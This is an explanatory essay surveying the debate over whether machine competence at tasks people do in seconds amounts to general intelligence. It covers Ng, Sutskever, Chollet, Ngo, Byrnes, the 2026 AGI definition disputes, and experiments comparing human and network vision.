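# Whether skill at short tasks implies general intelligence in machine learning

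## What the question asks and where it came from

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire skills from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of its successes in the 2010s came in tasks that people do almost without thinking, such as recognising a face or a spoken word. Researchers disagree about how much these successes show about general intelligence. A system that matches people on tasks of a few seconds might already be generally intelligent, or close to it. But making long plans and handling unfamiliar situations might require abilities that no amount of skill at quick tasks provides.

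### Ng's one-second rule

The simplest starting point for the question is a rule of thumb for business executives. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, a Harvard Business Review article, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably automate, either then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Andrew Ng had led the Google Brain research team and was then running an AI group of about 1,200 people at the Chinese search company Baidu. His examples were watching security video for suspicious behaviour, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

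Ng returned to the example of the security guard in conference remarks that he shared in June 2017. A guard checks a video feed for people and judges whether they are doing anything suspicious. Each check takes about a second, and the job consists of many such checks in a row, so Ng thought that software could take over much of it. This reasoning extends the rule from tasks that take a second to a shift that lasts hours.

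The systems Ng had in mind all used supervised learning, in which software is trained on many paired examples of an input A and a response B so that it can produce B when given A. Their weakness was that they needed a lot of data. Ng estimated that a program that tags photographs needs tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and that a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. Soon afterwards, in the Stanford talk *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, Ng said that Baidu's face recognition was trained on 200 million images.

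He also explained there why tasks people can do are easier to automate. People have shown that the task is possible, they can supply examples, and they can often say why the software went wrong. How many examples they can supply depends heavily on how long the task takes. Someone who labels one picture a second produces 100,000 examples in about 28 hours, but 100,000 month-long projects would take one person more than 8,000 years.

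Ng presented the rule as a guide for Baidu's product managers, not as a theory of intelligence. He told the Stanford audience that it was imperfect and erred in both directions, and that someone had earlier advised the managers to assume that AI could do anything. In the original article, Ng wrote that human intelligence does much more than turn A into B, and that nobody yet saw a clear path to higher levels of machine intelligence. He added that one-second tasks are often part of a larger process, and that somebody has to work out how the parts connect. He also told the journalist Adam Lashinsky that machines are bad at context, and guessed that a computer able to conduct an entertaining interview on stage was a long way off (Lashinsky, 2017, *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*, in Fortune).

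### The argument from slow neurons

Ng generalised his rule from dozens of projects. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI, had based a similar claim on biology. His claim concerns neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, input units receive the information, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie in between. In a deep network, the hidden units are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the one before it.

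In January 2015, Sutskever argued in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* that a large ten-layer neural network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, including recognising an object, a face or an emotion. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so in a tenth of a second neurons can fire only about ten times in sequence, however many work in parallel. One layer of an artificial network performs one such step, with all its units working in parallel. Sutskever also argued that if even one person has learned to do some very complex task in a fraction of a second, that is strong evidence that a network could do it too. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, a machine learning lecture that used Sutskever's slides, called the argument "The Deep Learning Hypothesis".

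Sutskever called this a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact. It concerns only what a network could do if its connections had the right strengths. Finding those strengths is a separate problem, for which Sutskever, like Ng, asked for a large set of labelled examples. In one experiment, he trained networks on parity, the problem of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A suitable network can compute this easily, but training succeeded for strings of 25 and 29 digits and never for 31. He did not conclude that longer strings were impossible.

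In an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever called the reasoning about neurons an old argument and recalled a paper from the early 1980s without naming it. The most likely candidate is *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. They pointed out that neurons working in milliseconds must produce complex behaviour within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for fewer than a hundred steps. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called this small number of sequential steps the most obvious limit that biology puts on theories of thinking.

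*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) estimates how many steps the brain can take in a short task. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic operation. At five milliseconds per operation, that allows 100 steps, so the paper calls the result the "hundred-step-rule". The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were less general. Feldman and his colleagues concluded that the brain could not be running programs like those, and they treated the rule as a constraint on models of the mind. They also expected people to design the networks, with learning as a way to improve them. Sutskever used the same arithmetic to make a positive prediction about what large trained networks could do.

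An old objection is that the argument depends on what counts as a step. A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong illustrates this with clicking "print" on a computer, which is one step for the user and many for the machine. If one firing of a real neuron does the work of many artificial units in sequence, ten layers may be too few. Sutskever granted that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, but said they might also be much less powerful. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for treating, in a 2024 talk, the two kinds of neuron as equivalent.

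Even if the objection fails, the argument covers only short tasks. If a neuron fires 100 times a second, an hour of thought has room for 360,000 sequential steps, and an eight-hour day for almost three million. The argument doesn't guarantee that a ten-layer network can handle tasks of that length. Sutskever recognized this limit. He told Beyer that depth is the sequential part of a network and the source of its power, and that he thought it extremely important to find out whether learning systems could carry out longer sequences of computation.

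### Training, language models and agents

Training sets the strengths of a network's connections, called weights, which typically start at random values. A program measures how far the network's output for a given input is from the wanted one, and a procedure called gradient descent changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over many batches of examples. Ng explained it to his Stanford audience with house prices. Given enough houses with their prices, the network forms its own intermediate quantities that help it predict, so nobody has to specify that family size, school quality and walkability affect the price. When training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the system.

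A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). This still involves an A and a B, where A is the text so far and B is the next word. The text already contains the next word, so nobody needs to label anything, and any writing can provide examples. To produce an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program or a person scores the result.

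Ng's rule concerned tasks taken one at a time. A photo tagger and a speech recogniser, for example, were separate programs, each built from its own data. A thousand such programs could cover a thousand quick tasks, but few people would have called the collection a mind. One language model can translate a sentence, correct a line of code and judge the tone of a letter without separate training for each. It is therefore now natural to ask about a single system that is good at most short tasks, which is the version of the question that matters for general intelligence.

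An agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. A surrounding program gives it a goal and tools, such as ones for opening files, searching the web or running commands. The model writes out an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This loop can run for minutes or days. Like the work of Ng's security guard, an agent's work is a series of many quick responses, but each of the agent's responses may depend on all the earlier ones.

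### Why task length is counted in human time

Ng measured a task by how long a person has to think about it, and researchers have largely continued to use human time. Machine time would be a poor measure because a faster chip shortens it without making the model more capable. Human time stays the same whichever system attempts the task, and it relates directly to the work that people are paid for. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs. A short-horizon task is one that a competent person finishes in seconds, or at most a few minutes, which is a longer limit than Ng's one second or Sutskever's tenth of a second. Researchers also use benchmarks based on human time to estimate a system's time horizon, the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

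The time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Most people need several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator can do almost instantly. The time also depends on the person, since a chess master may see in a second a move that a beginner would not find in an hour.

Tasks can be long in different ways. Sorting 10,000 photographs at one second each takes nearly three hours, but each photograph can be sorted independently, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the rest. Tracing a fault in a large program may take just as long, and there the choice of each test depends on the result of the last. The guard's shift is mostly like sorting photographs, which may be why Ng's step from the single glance to the whole job looks so easy.

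### From short tasks to general intelligence

General intelligence, in a rough first sense, is the ability to do most of the kinds of mental work that people do, including kinds one has not met before. The inference at issue then has two parts:

1. Premise: given enough data, an AI system can match people on tasks that take them seconds.
2. Conclusion: such a system is generally intelligent.

The premise doesn't cover long or unfamiliar tasks, so the conclusion needs a further claim. The debate includes three such claims, often mixed together, and any one would be enough if true. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single job. Suppose a tennis club hires a developer to build a website where members can reserve courts, and the work takes six weeks.

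According to the composition claim, long tasks are chains of short ones, so skill at the short ones is enough. Much of the developer's work fits this description, such as reading a member's complaint, guessing which file is responsible, changing a line, running the test, and reading the error message. Other parts are harder to divide. In the first week the developer decides how to store the bookings, and it becomes clear whether that was a good decision only in the fifth week, when the club asks for reservations that repeat every Tuesday. A defender of the composition claim has to break this decision into short tasks too, perhaps listing the options, imagining one change the club might want, and checking each option against it. Someone also has to divide the project, and if a human manager cuts it into five-minute pieces for the system to complete, the manager has done the planning.

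It would count against composition if a system did every piece correctly when given them separately but failed at the project when it had to link the pieces itself, even with full notes on its work so far. It would also count against composition if researchers found a necessary part of the work that nobody can break into pieces small enough for a competent stranger to do in a few minutes.

The transfer claim holds that training a system to be good at short tasks also makes it good at long and unfamiliar ones, whether or not the long tasks are really chains of short ones. On this view, a model that has become very good at writing single functions and answering short questions has also learned much of what a project requires, such as keeping a goal in view, noticing that a plan has gone wrong, and making sense of a payment service that did not exist when the training data was collected. The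 premise's words "given enough data" matter most for this claim, because there is little data on unfamiliar situations.

If systems kept improving at short tasks but not at long ones, that would be evidence against transfer from short tasks to long ones. So would a sharp drop in performance when a familiar kind of problem appears in an unfamiliar form. Building a complete website is weak evidence for transfer, because the developer may have trained the system on thousands of complete software projects. In that case, its success would show what practice on long tasks can do, and leave open how much practice on short tasks helps with long ones.

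The definition claim is that matching people across most short tasks already is general intelligence. On this view, a system that can do this but cannot run a six-week project is a general intelligence with a limitation. Richard Ngo's term t-AGI, which attaches a time limit to the comparison with human experts, allows for such a description. Failure to finish the tennis club's website could not refute the claim, because the claim doesn't predict success there. A good reason to think that general intelligence requires something short tasks cannot reveal, such as the ability to learn a new trade over several months, would count against it. So would a demonstration that a system could pass nearly all the short tasks by recalling stored answers to very similar questions.

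## Arguments about what general intelligence means

Whether the definition claim is true depends on what "general intelligence" means. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several meanings, and some argue that skill is the wrong thing to measure.

### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against using skill to measure intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can make a program good at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more examples. With no limit on either, Chollet argued, developers can give any level of skill to a program that can do nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was useless for anything except similar board games.

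Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that also work for learning other things. High skill in a person is therefore good evidence of general intelligence. The same inference is unsafe for a program, because it may have reached that skill by a shortcut.

Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores every situation it has encountered, along with a good response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. More data improves its performance on the task but not its ability to generalize beyond its examples, which depends only on its fixed measure of similarity. With enough examples, it could still master any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, including any video game.

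Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 resembled this program more than their results suggested. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

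He therefore proposed to measure intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains, over some range of tasks, from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) gives a simplified form:

*intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills ÷ the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them*

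Chollet also included the difficulty of generalisation, which the simplified form leaves out. A system deserves more credit when the test differs a lot from what it practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

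His formal version also separates the learner, called an "intelligent system", from what it produces, a frozen "skill program" that is then tested. When developers train a network to play a game, the training procedure is part of the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. It isn't obvious which category a language model belongs in. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, but it can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its input, which looks like learning on a small scale.

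Chollet's argument is a serious problem for the premise that AI can match people on short tasks "given enough data", since unlimited data is one of the two things he said can produce skill without intelligence. But the argument is strongest against a fixed list of tasks that developers know in advance, and short tasks can also be new. For example, a tester can explain an invented card game and ask for a sensible first move in a couple of minutes, and no developer can prepare for every such game. Chollet accepted that a task can demonstrate intelligence if it tests the acquisition of skills across a broad range of tasks, and his own benchmark, ARC, consists of small unfamiliar puzzles. A system that also matched people on short tasks of this kind would meet much of his requirement.

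Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency because he wanted a useful target for research, and he didn't present this as the one true meaning of the word. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### What people do without concentrating

The definition claim compares machines with people, and the writer Sarah Constantin questioned the human side of that comparison. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), she wrote that samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looked like ordinary news stories, press releases and fantasy novels when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed that the unicorns in one sample had one horn and then four, and that in another, day turned to dusk as the morning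 mist cleared. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, if the judge was not concentrating.

Constantin suspected that people also produce much of their speech on autopilot. She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had graded student essays for eighteen years and thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, but most of them failed a simple mathematics problem. If effortless talk requires so little reasoning, a machine that matches it has matched a part of human thought that does not depend on general intelligence.

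Constantin's evidence was personal, and several readers replied that they could easily judge intelligence from conversation. She answered that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed. The essay also repeated her hypothesis that machine learning could handle effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful reasoning. The hypothesis fairly described GPT-2, but it is no longer true. By early 2026, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, the best language models performed at gold-medal level in olympiads, which require effortful reasoning.

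Effort also differs from length, since a careful reader needs only a few seconds to notice that a unicorn has been given four horns. Constantin's argument therefore works against a definition based on Ng's one-second tasks, many of which people do without effort, but has less force against one that includes a few minutes of close reading or calculation.

### General intelligence with a time limit

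Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed to stop treating general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. His examples run from a second to a year:

| Time for the expert | Tasks on which the system would have to beat the expert |
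|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, predicting what happens if someone pushes a string |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion, learning the rules of a new game |
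| 1 day | Insightful essays, negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, running a scientific experiment |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. The machine can take any amount of time, and Ngo set aside the question of how many copies of it run at once. He compared the machine with experts because most people have too little experience of chess or programming for "better than most humans" to mean much. He also extended the idea to groups, so that a (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat eight billion people working together for a year.

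In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He expected progress towards longer times to be hard because a system has to stay coherent throughout a task. People still struggle with this, although he assumed evolution had selected for it strongly. The longer a language model works, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power, and each attempt takes more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. He also thought current designs might be badly suited to long tasks, but gave this little weight because he expected researchers to find fixes.

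The framework turns the definition claim into a choice of t. Two people can agree on every measurement even if one calls a 1-minute AGI generally intelligent and the other waits for a 1-month AGI. Ngo's scale stops at a year because he thought people can almost always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. This is the composition claim limited to parts that may each take up to a year. One reader objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes people longer than a year. The reader argued that an AI system that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still fall short of people.

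### Snap answers that rest on long study

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a related difficulty in reply to Ngo's post. The physicist Edward Witten could draw on intuitions built up over decades of study to answer, in one second, many questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI system of the time. If t counts only the time between the question and the answer, a 1-second AGI has to match that expertise. Byrnes suggested that the person in the comparison should start out knowing only what appears many times on the internet.

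He then gave an example from his work on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had a set of concepts that fitted this one device. If someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could list the effects on performance and start proposing remedies within seconds, even if the question had never come up before. But he thought the important ability was the one he had used in the preceding weeks to build concepts for a device unlike anything described online.

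Ngo replied that his framework already covers this, because doing a month of new research on lidar is a one-month task and so requires a 1-month AGI. He considered it unfair to ask a machine the specific questions that an expert has just spent a month studying, since that choice of questions favours the expert. He added that most human knowledge is on the internet, so finding such questions would require cherry-picking.

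Byrnes answered that the expert could choose the question. Witten, for example, could pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then answer it himself. People choose which areas to explore, and Byrnes thought that this was an important part of their ability. Ngo replied that an AI system could also pose a question that no person could answer in one second, such as a hard calculation. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could not answer Witten's question even if it had a thousand years. Ngo answered that the whole point of the framework was to set a time limit for people and none for machines.

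After arguing with Ngo mostly about what makes a comparison fair, Byrnes compared two tasks that each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar. He expected language models to manage the summary soon, but never to do the research unless someone invented new learning algorithms. Ngo agreed that models would not learn to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected them to do so closer together than one would think without his framework. He also thought the summary was harder than it looked, because an expert who spends a month on a book explores a rich set of connected ideas in it.

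Byrnes developed the objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and the discussion below it. In his thought experiment, developers remove every trace of linear algebra from the training data, train a language model on the rest, and then put linear algebra textbooks into its input. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail at hard questions that the books didn't directly answer, because the ideas build on one another and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through them each time it produces a word. By contrast, a student new to the subject changes her brain as she reads, so after some weeks the sentences that were once gibberish make sense to her.

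One critic answered that a model can write notes and read them back. Each word it writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first, so the number of consecutive steps has no fixed limit. Byrnes compared these notes to more pages of a textbook that the model cannot understand. The critic thought further training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes said nobody had run the experiment, so neither side had direct evidence.

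Another critic pointed out that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out software tasks that take a person eight hours, which involve navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks without learning anything new. But by that reasoning, almost any success can count as a new mixture of old knowledge. The linear algebra experiment would be a better test because it establishes beforehand what the model cannot have read.

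### Whether current systems already qualify

In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in Nature that current language models are already generally intelligent. According to Johnson, they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has, or a human way of thinking, since the human brain is only one possible design.

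Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. For this tier, Johnson cites an experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second requires olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly anyone reaches the third.

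Their case doesn't depend only on tasks that take seconds, since olympiad problems take strong contestants an hour or more. But their principle of fairness supports the definition claim. People call their neighbours intelligent after a few conversations, without asking whether they could run a six-week software project, though many could not. Anyone who requires more of a machine before calling it intelligent has to explain why.

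The essay also challenges Chollet's measure. A reader quotes the passage below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In it, Chen and his co-authors grant that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do, but argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but a person who learned every skill ten times as fast would be much more useful in a new job, and Chollet wanted to measure that difference.

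The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the same report, rejected the idea that behaviour alone can show whether a machine is intelligent. An enormous look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to anything a person might type, but nobody would call it intelligent. When people infer intelligence from what someone says, they also know that the speaker has a human brain. Maudlin thought it reasonable, not prejudiced, to consider what is known about how a machine came to produce its answers.

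Maudlin's table could not exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible questions are far too many to store, so a real system that handles open-ended short questions must generalise to some extent. Maudlin granted that the table was impossibly large and said he was making a conceptual point. His argument holds as a point about what general intelligence means, but it is a weak reason to think that language models merely recall answers. How far they can generalise beyond the examples they have seen is an open question.

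In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that Chen and his co-authors had weakened the original meaning of AGI, which they said was robust, flexible competence across many environments, especially new ones. They granted that models had solved some open problems in mathematics, but thought that success on individual tasks was not enough. They recalled a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including some they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly. They also cited a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models remained confident.

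The news comparison is the more useful of the two examples because it identifies a difference in behaviour that a test of final answers would miss. But it doesn't show that general intelligence requires human caution, and people are often overconfident too.

A much more detailed standard appeared a few months before the essay in Nature. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, required an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and to be at least as good at using them. Marcus was among the 33 authors. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of work on human test results, and gave each ability ten points. A system with all 100 points would be an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57:

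| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Both models have had successors, so the table's scores are not current, but the kinds of task it covers matter more here. Most are short, such as solving an equation, describing a picture or repeating a list of digits, and none resembles a six-week project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept something close to the definition claim, with one exception. Testing long-term memory also takes only a minute or so, but hours or days have to pass between telling the system something and asking about it, so a set of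 separate short tasks, each starting from nothing, would never reveal the zero score for long-term memory.

The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which multiply scores so that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average there is 80 out of 100, and its geometric mean is 6.3. By the same method, a true zero for storing memories would reduce GPT-5's overall score from 57 to zero. The arithmetic doesn't show whether one missing ability should count for so much. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compared the poor memory of language models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and did not think that such a deficit stops anyone from being generally intelligent.

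### Whether people are general

All these standards treat people as the model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that people are general at all. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, seems brilliant only in comparison with other humans, because programs that play far better than he does are not especially difficult to write.

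Chollet used a route-finding problem to illustrate the limits of human intelligence. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points. When researchers asked them for the longest route instead, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet still called human intelligence general "in a limited sense", because it extends far beyond the tasks that shaped its evolution.

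Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first is about an ideal brain with unlimited resources.

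Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the term AGI and aiming for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to a new task. This is close to Chollet's position, though they criticise him for using the word "general". If they are right, the definition claim fails, because nobody is generally intelligent. But this doesn't much help the tennis club, because its human developer isn't general in their sense either and can still finish the website.

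### Which disagreements are about words

A system might answer almost every short question as well as an expert, but forget each conversation when it ends and be unable to finish a website for a club. Chen and colleagues' standards would give it a good claim to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it less than 100 points, Ngo might call it a 1-minute AGI, and Goldfeder and colleagues would say that neither it nor a human web developer is general. They could all expect the same behavior from the system and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

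Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested whether published definitions of AGI support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported it. Definitions based on human psychological tests or on skill-acquisition efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems replace workers. The verdicts are tentative because one person chose the definitions and judged the results, using sources from 2024 and 2025, but they illustrate how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The choice of definition can matter in practice, since some contracts give companies different rights once AGI exists.

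In other disagreements, the two sides predict different results. If Byrnes is right, models with fixed weights will keep failing at month-long work that requires new concepts, even after they master month-long work that doesn't. Ngo's view implies a smaller gap between these two kinds of work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect performance to fall in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. If models have the flexible competence that Chen and his co-authors describe, they should handle such changes about as well as humans do.

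For the definition claim, the most important question is whether performance on short tests predicts performance on long work. Psychologists use short tests to measure general intelligence in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these results g. They trust the tests partly because the scores predict achievements that take years, such as success at school. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to this research.

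The same method may not work for machines. A person with full marks in mathematics and no ability to store new memories would be a rare medical case, but GPT-5 had that profile. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise the assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. If AI systems that do better on short tests also do better on long projects, short tests will be as informative about machines as about people, and calling a high scorer generally intelligent will tell an employer something useful. If they do not, the definition claim might still be an acceptable use of words, but the club would have to test the system on a website before trusting it with one.

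## Experiments on tasks people do in seconds

Whether AI can match people on short tasks has to be tested by experiment, though people who argue about the definition of general intelligence usually assume it can. The best models in 2026 make few mistakes on short written questions, but they still misread pictures and scenes that people understand at a glance. The apparent size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers choose the tasks and what they ask of the people in the comparison.

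### What makes a comparison fair

A machine that fails at something people find easy may lack the ability, or something incidental may have kept it from using the ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, described this problem using an old distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

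Psychologists rely on the distinction when they study babies and animals, which can't explain themselves. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that the babies expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the capacity for language.

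Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed three conditions for comparing people with machines fairly. Researchers should put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, and give each the task in a form that suits it. One human limit is that vision is sharp only at the centre, while a network usually receives a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. Many networks are limited to a fixed list of labels, while a person can call an object anything.

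Firestone wanted to know whether machines see as people do, whereas the premise that AI can match people on short tasks is about results. It matters little to an employer whether a mistake came from missing knowledge or a blurred image. The cause still matters for predicting future performance, because a blurred image is usually easier to fix than missing knowledge.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

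Two years before Firestone's article, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had placed limits on both the people and the networks they compared in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer, often a photograph with small, carefully calculated changes. Such pictures fooled networks easily, and researchers generally assumed that they did not affect people.

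Elsayed and colleagues took photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage, and calculated changes that made ten networks mistake each subject for the other in its pair. They also gave the networks an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of a picture roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen.

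Two other networks, which were not used to calculate the changes, classified only 6% to 17% of the altered pictures correctly. When Elsayed and colleagues turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the pictures, these networks classified 85% to 95% correctly.

People also made more mistakes on the altered pictures. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on them than on clean pictures, and 22 were less accurate than on pictures with the upside-down changes. The second comparison is more telling because the upside-down changes spoil a picture about as much without pushing it towards the wrong animal. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to a network. They chose the answer that the alteration favoured significantly more than half the time.

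With unlimited time, people generally saw the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that feedback was the reason. The brain has many connections that carry signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, but 63 milliseconds leaves little time to use them. The networks in the experiment had no such connections. It is also possible that feedback doesn't make people harder to fool in general, and that pictures designed to fool networks without feedback don't work on people who can use it.

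The result fits Sutskever's argument that a network should be able to do whatever a person does in a tenth of a second, since people with even less time made some of the same mistakes as networks. But it also shows how low that standard is, because the same people did better when they could keep looking, and Ng's one-second rule allows time for that. The resemblance was also limited. The altered pictures made people somewhat less accurate but pushed the networks far below the 50% they would have scored by guessing.

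### Familiar objects in unfamiliar views

Networks of that period also failed on unaltered photographs. Firestone describes tests with unusual scenes and views, in which networks labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough and an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern as a chain-link fence. Many networks also labelled a cat as an elephant when researchers gave its image the texture of elephant skin. People can recognise a school bus on its side, even though few have seen one.

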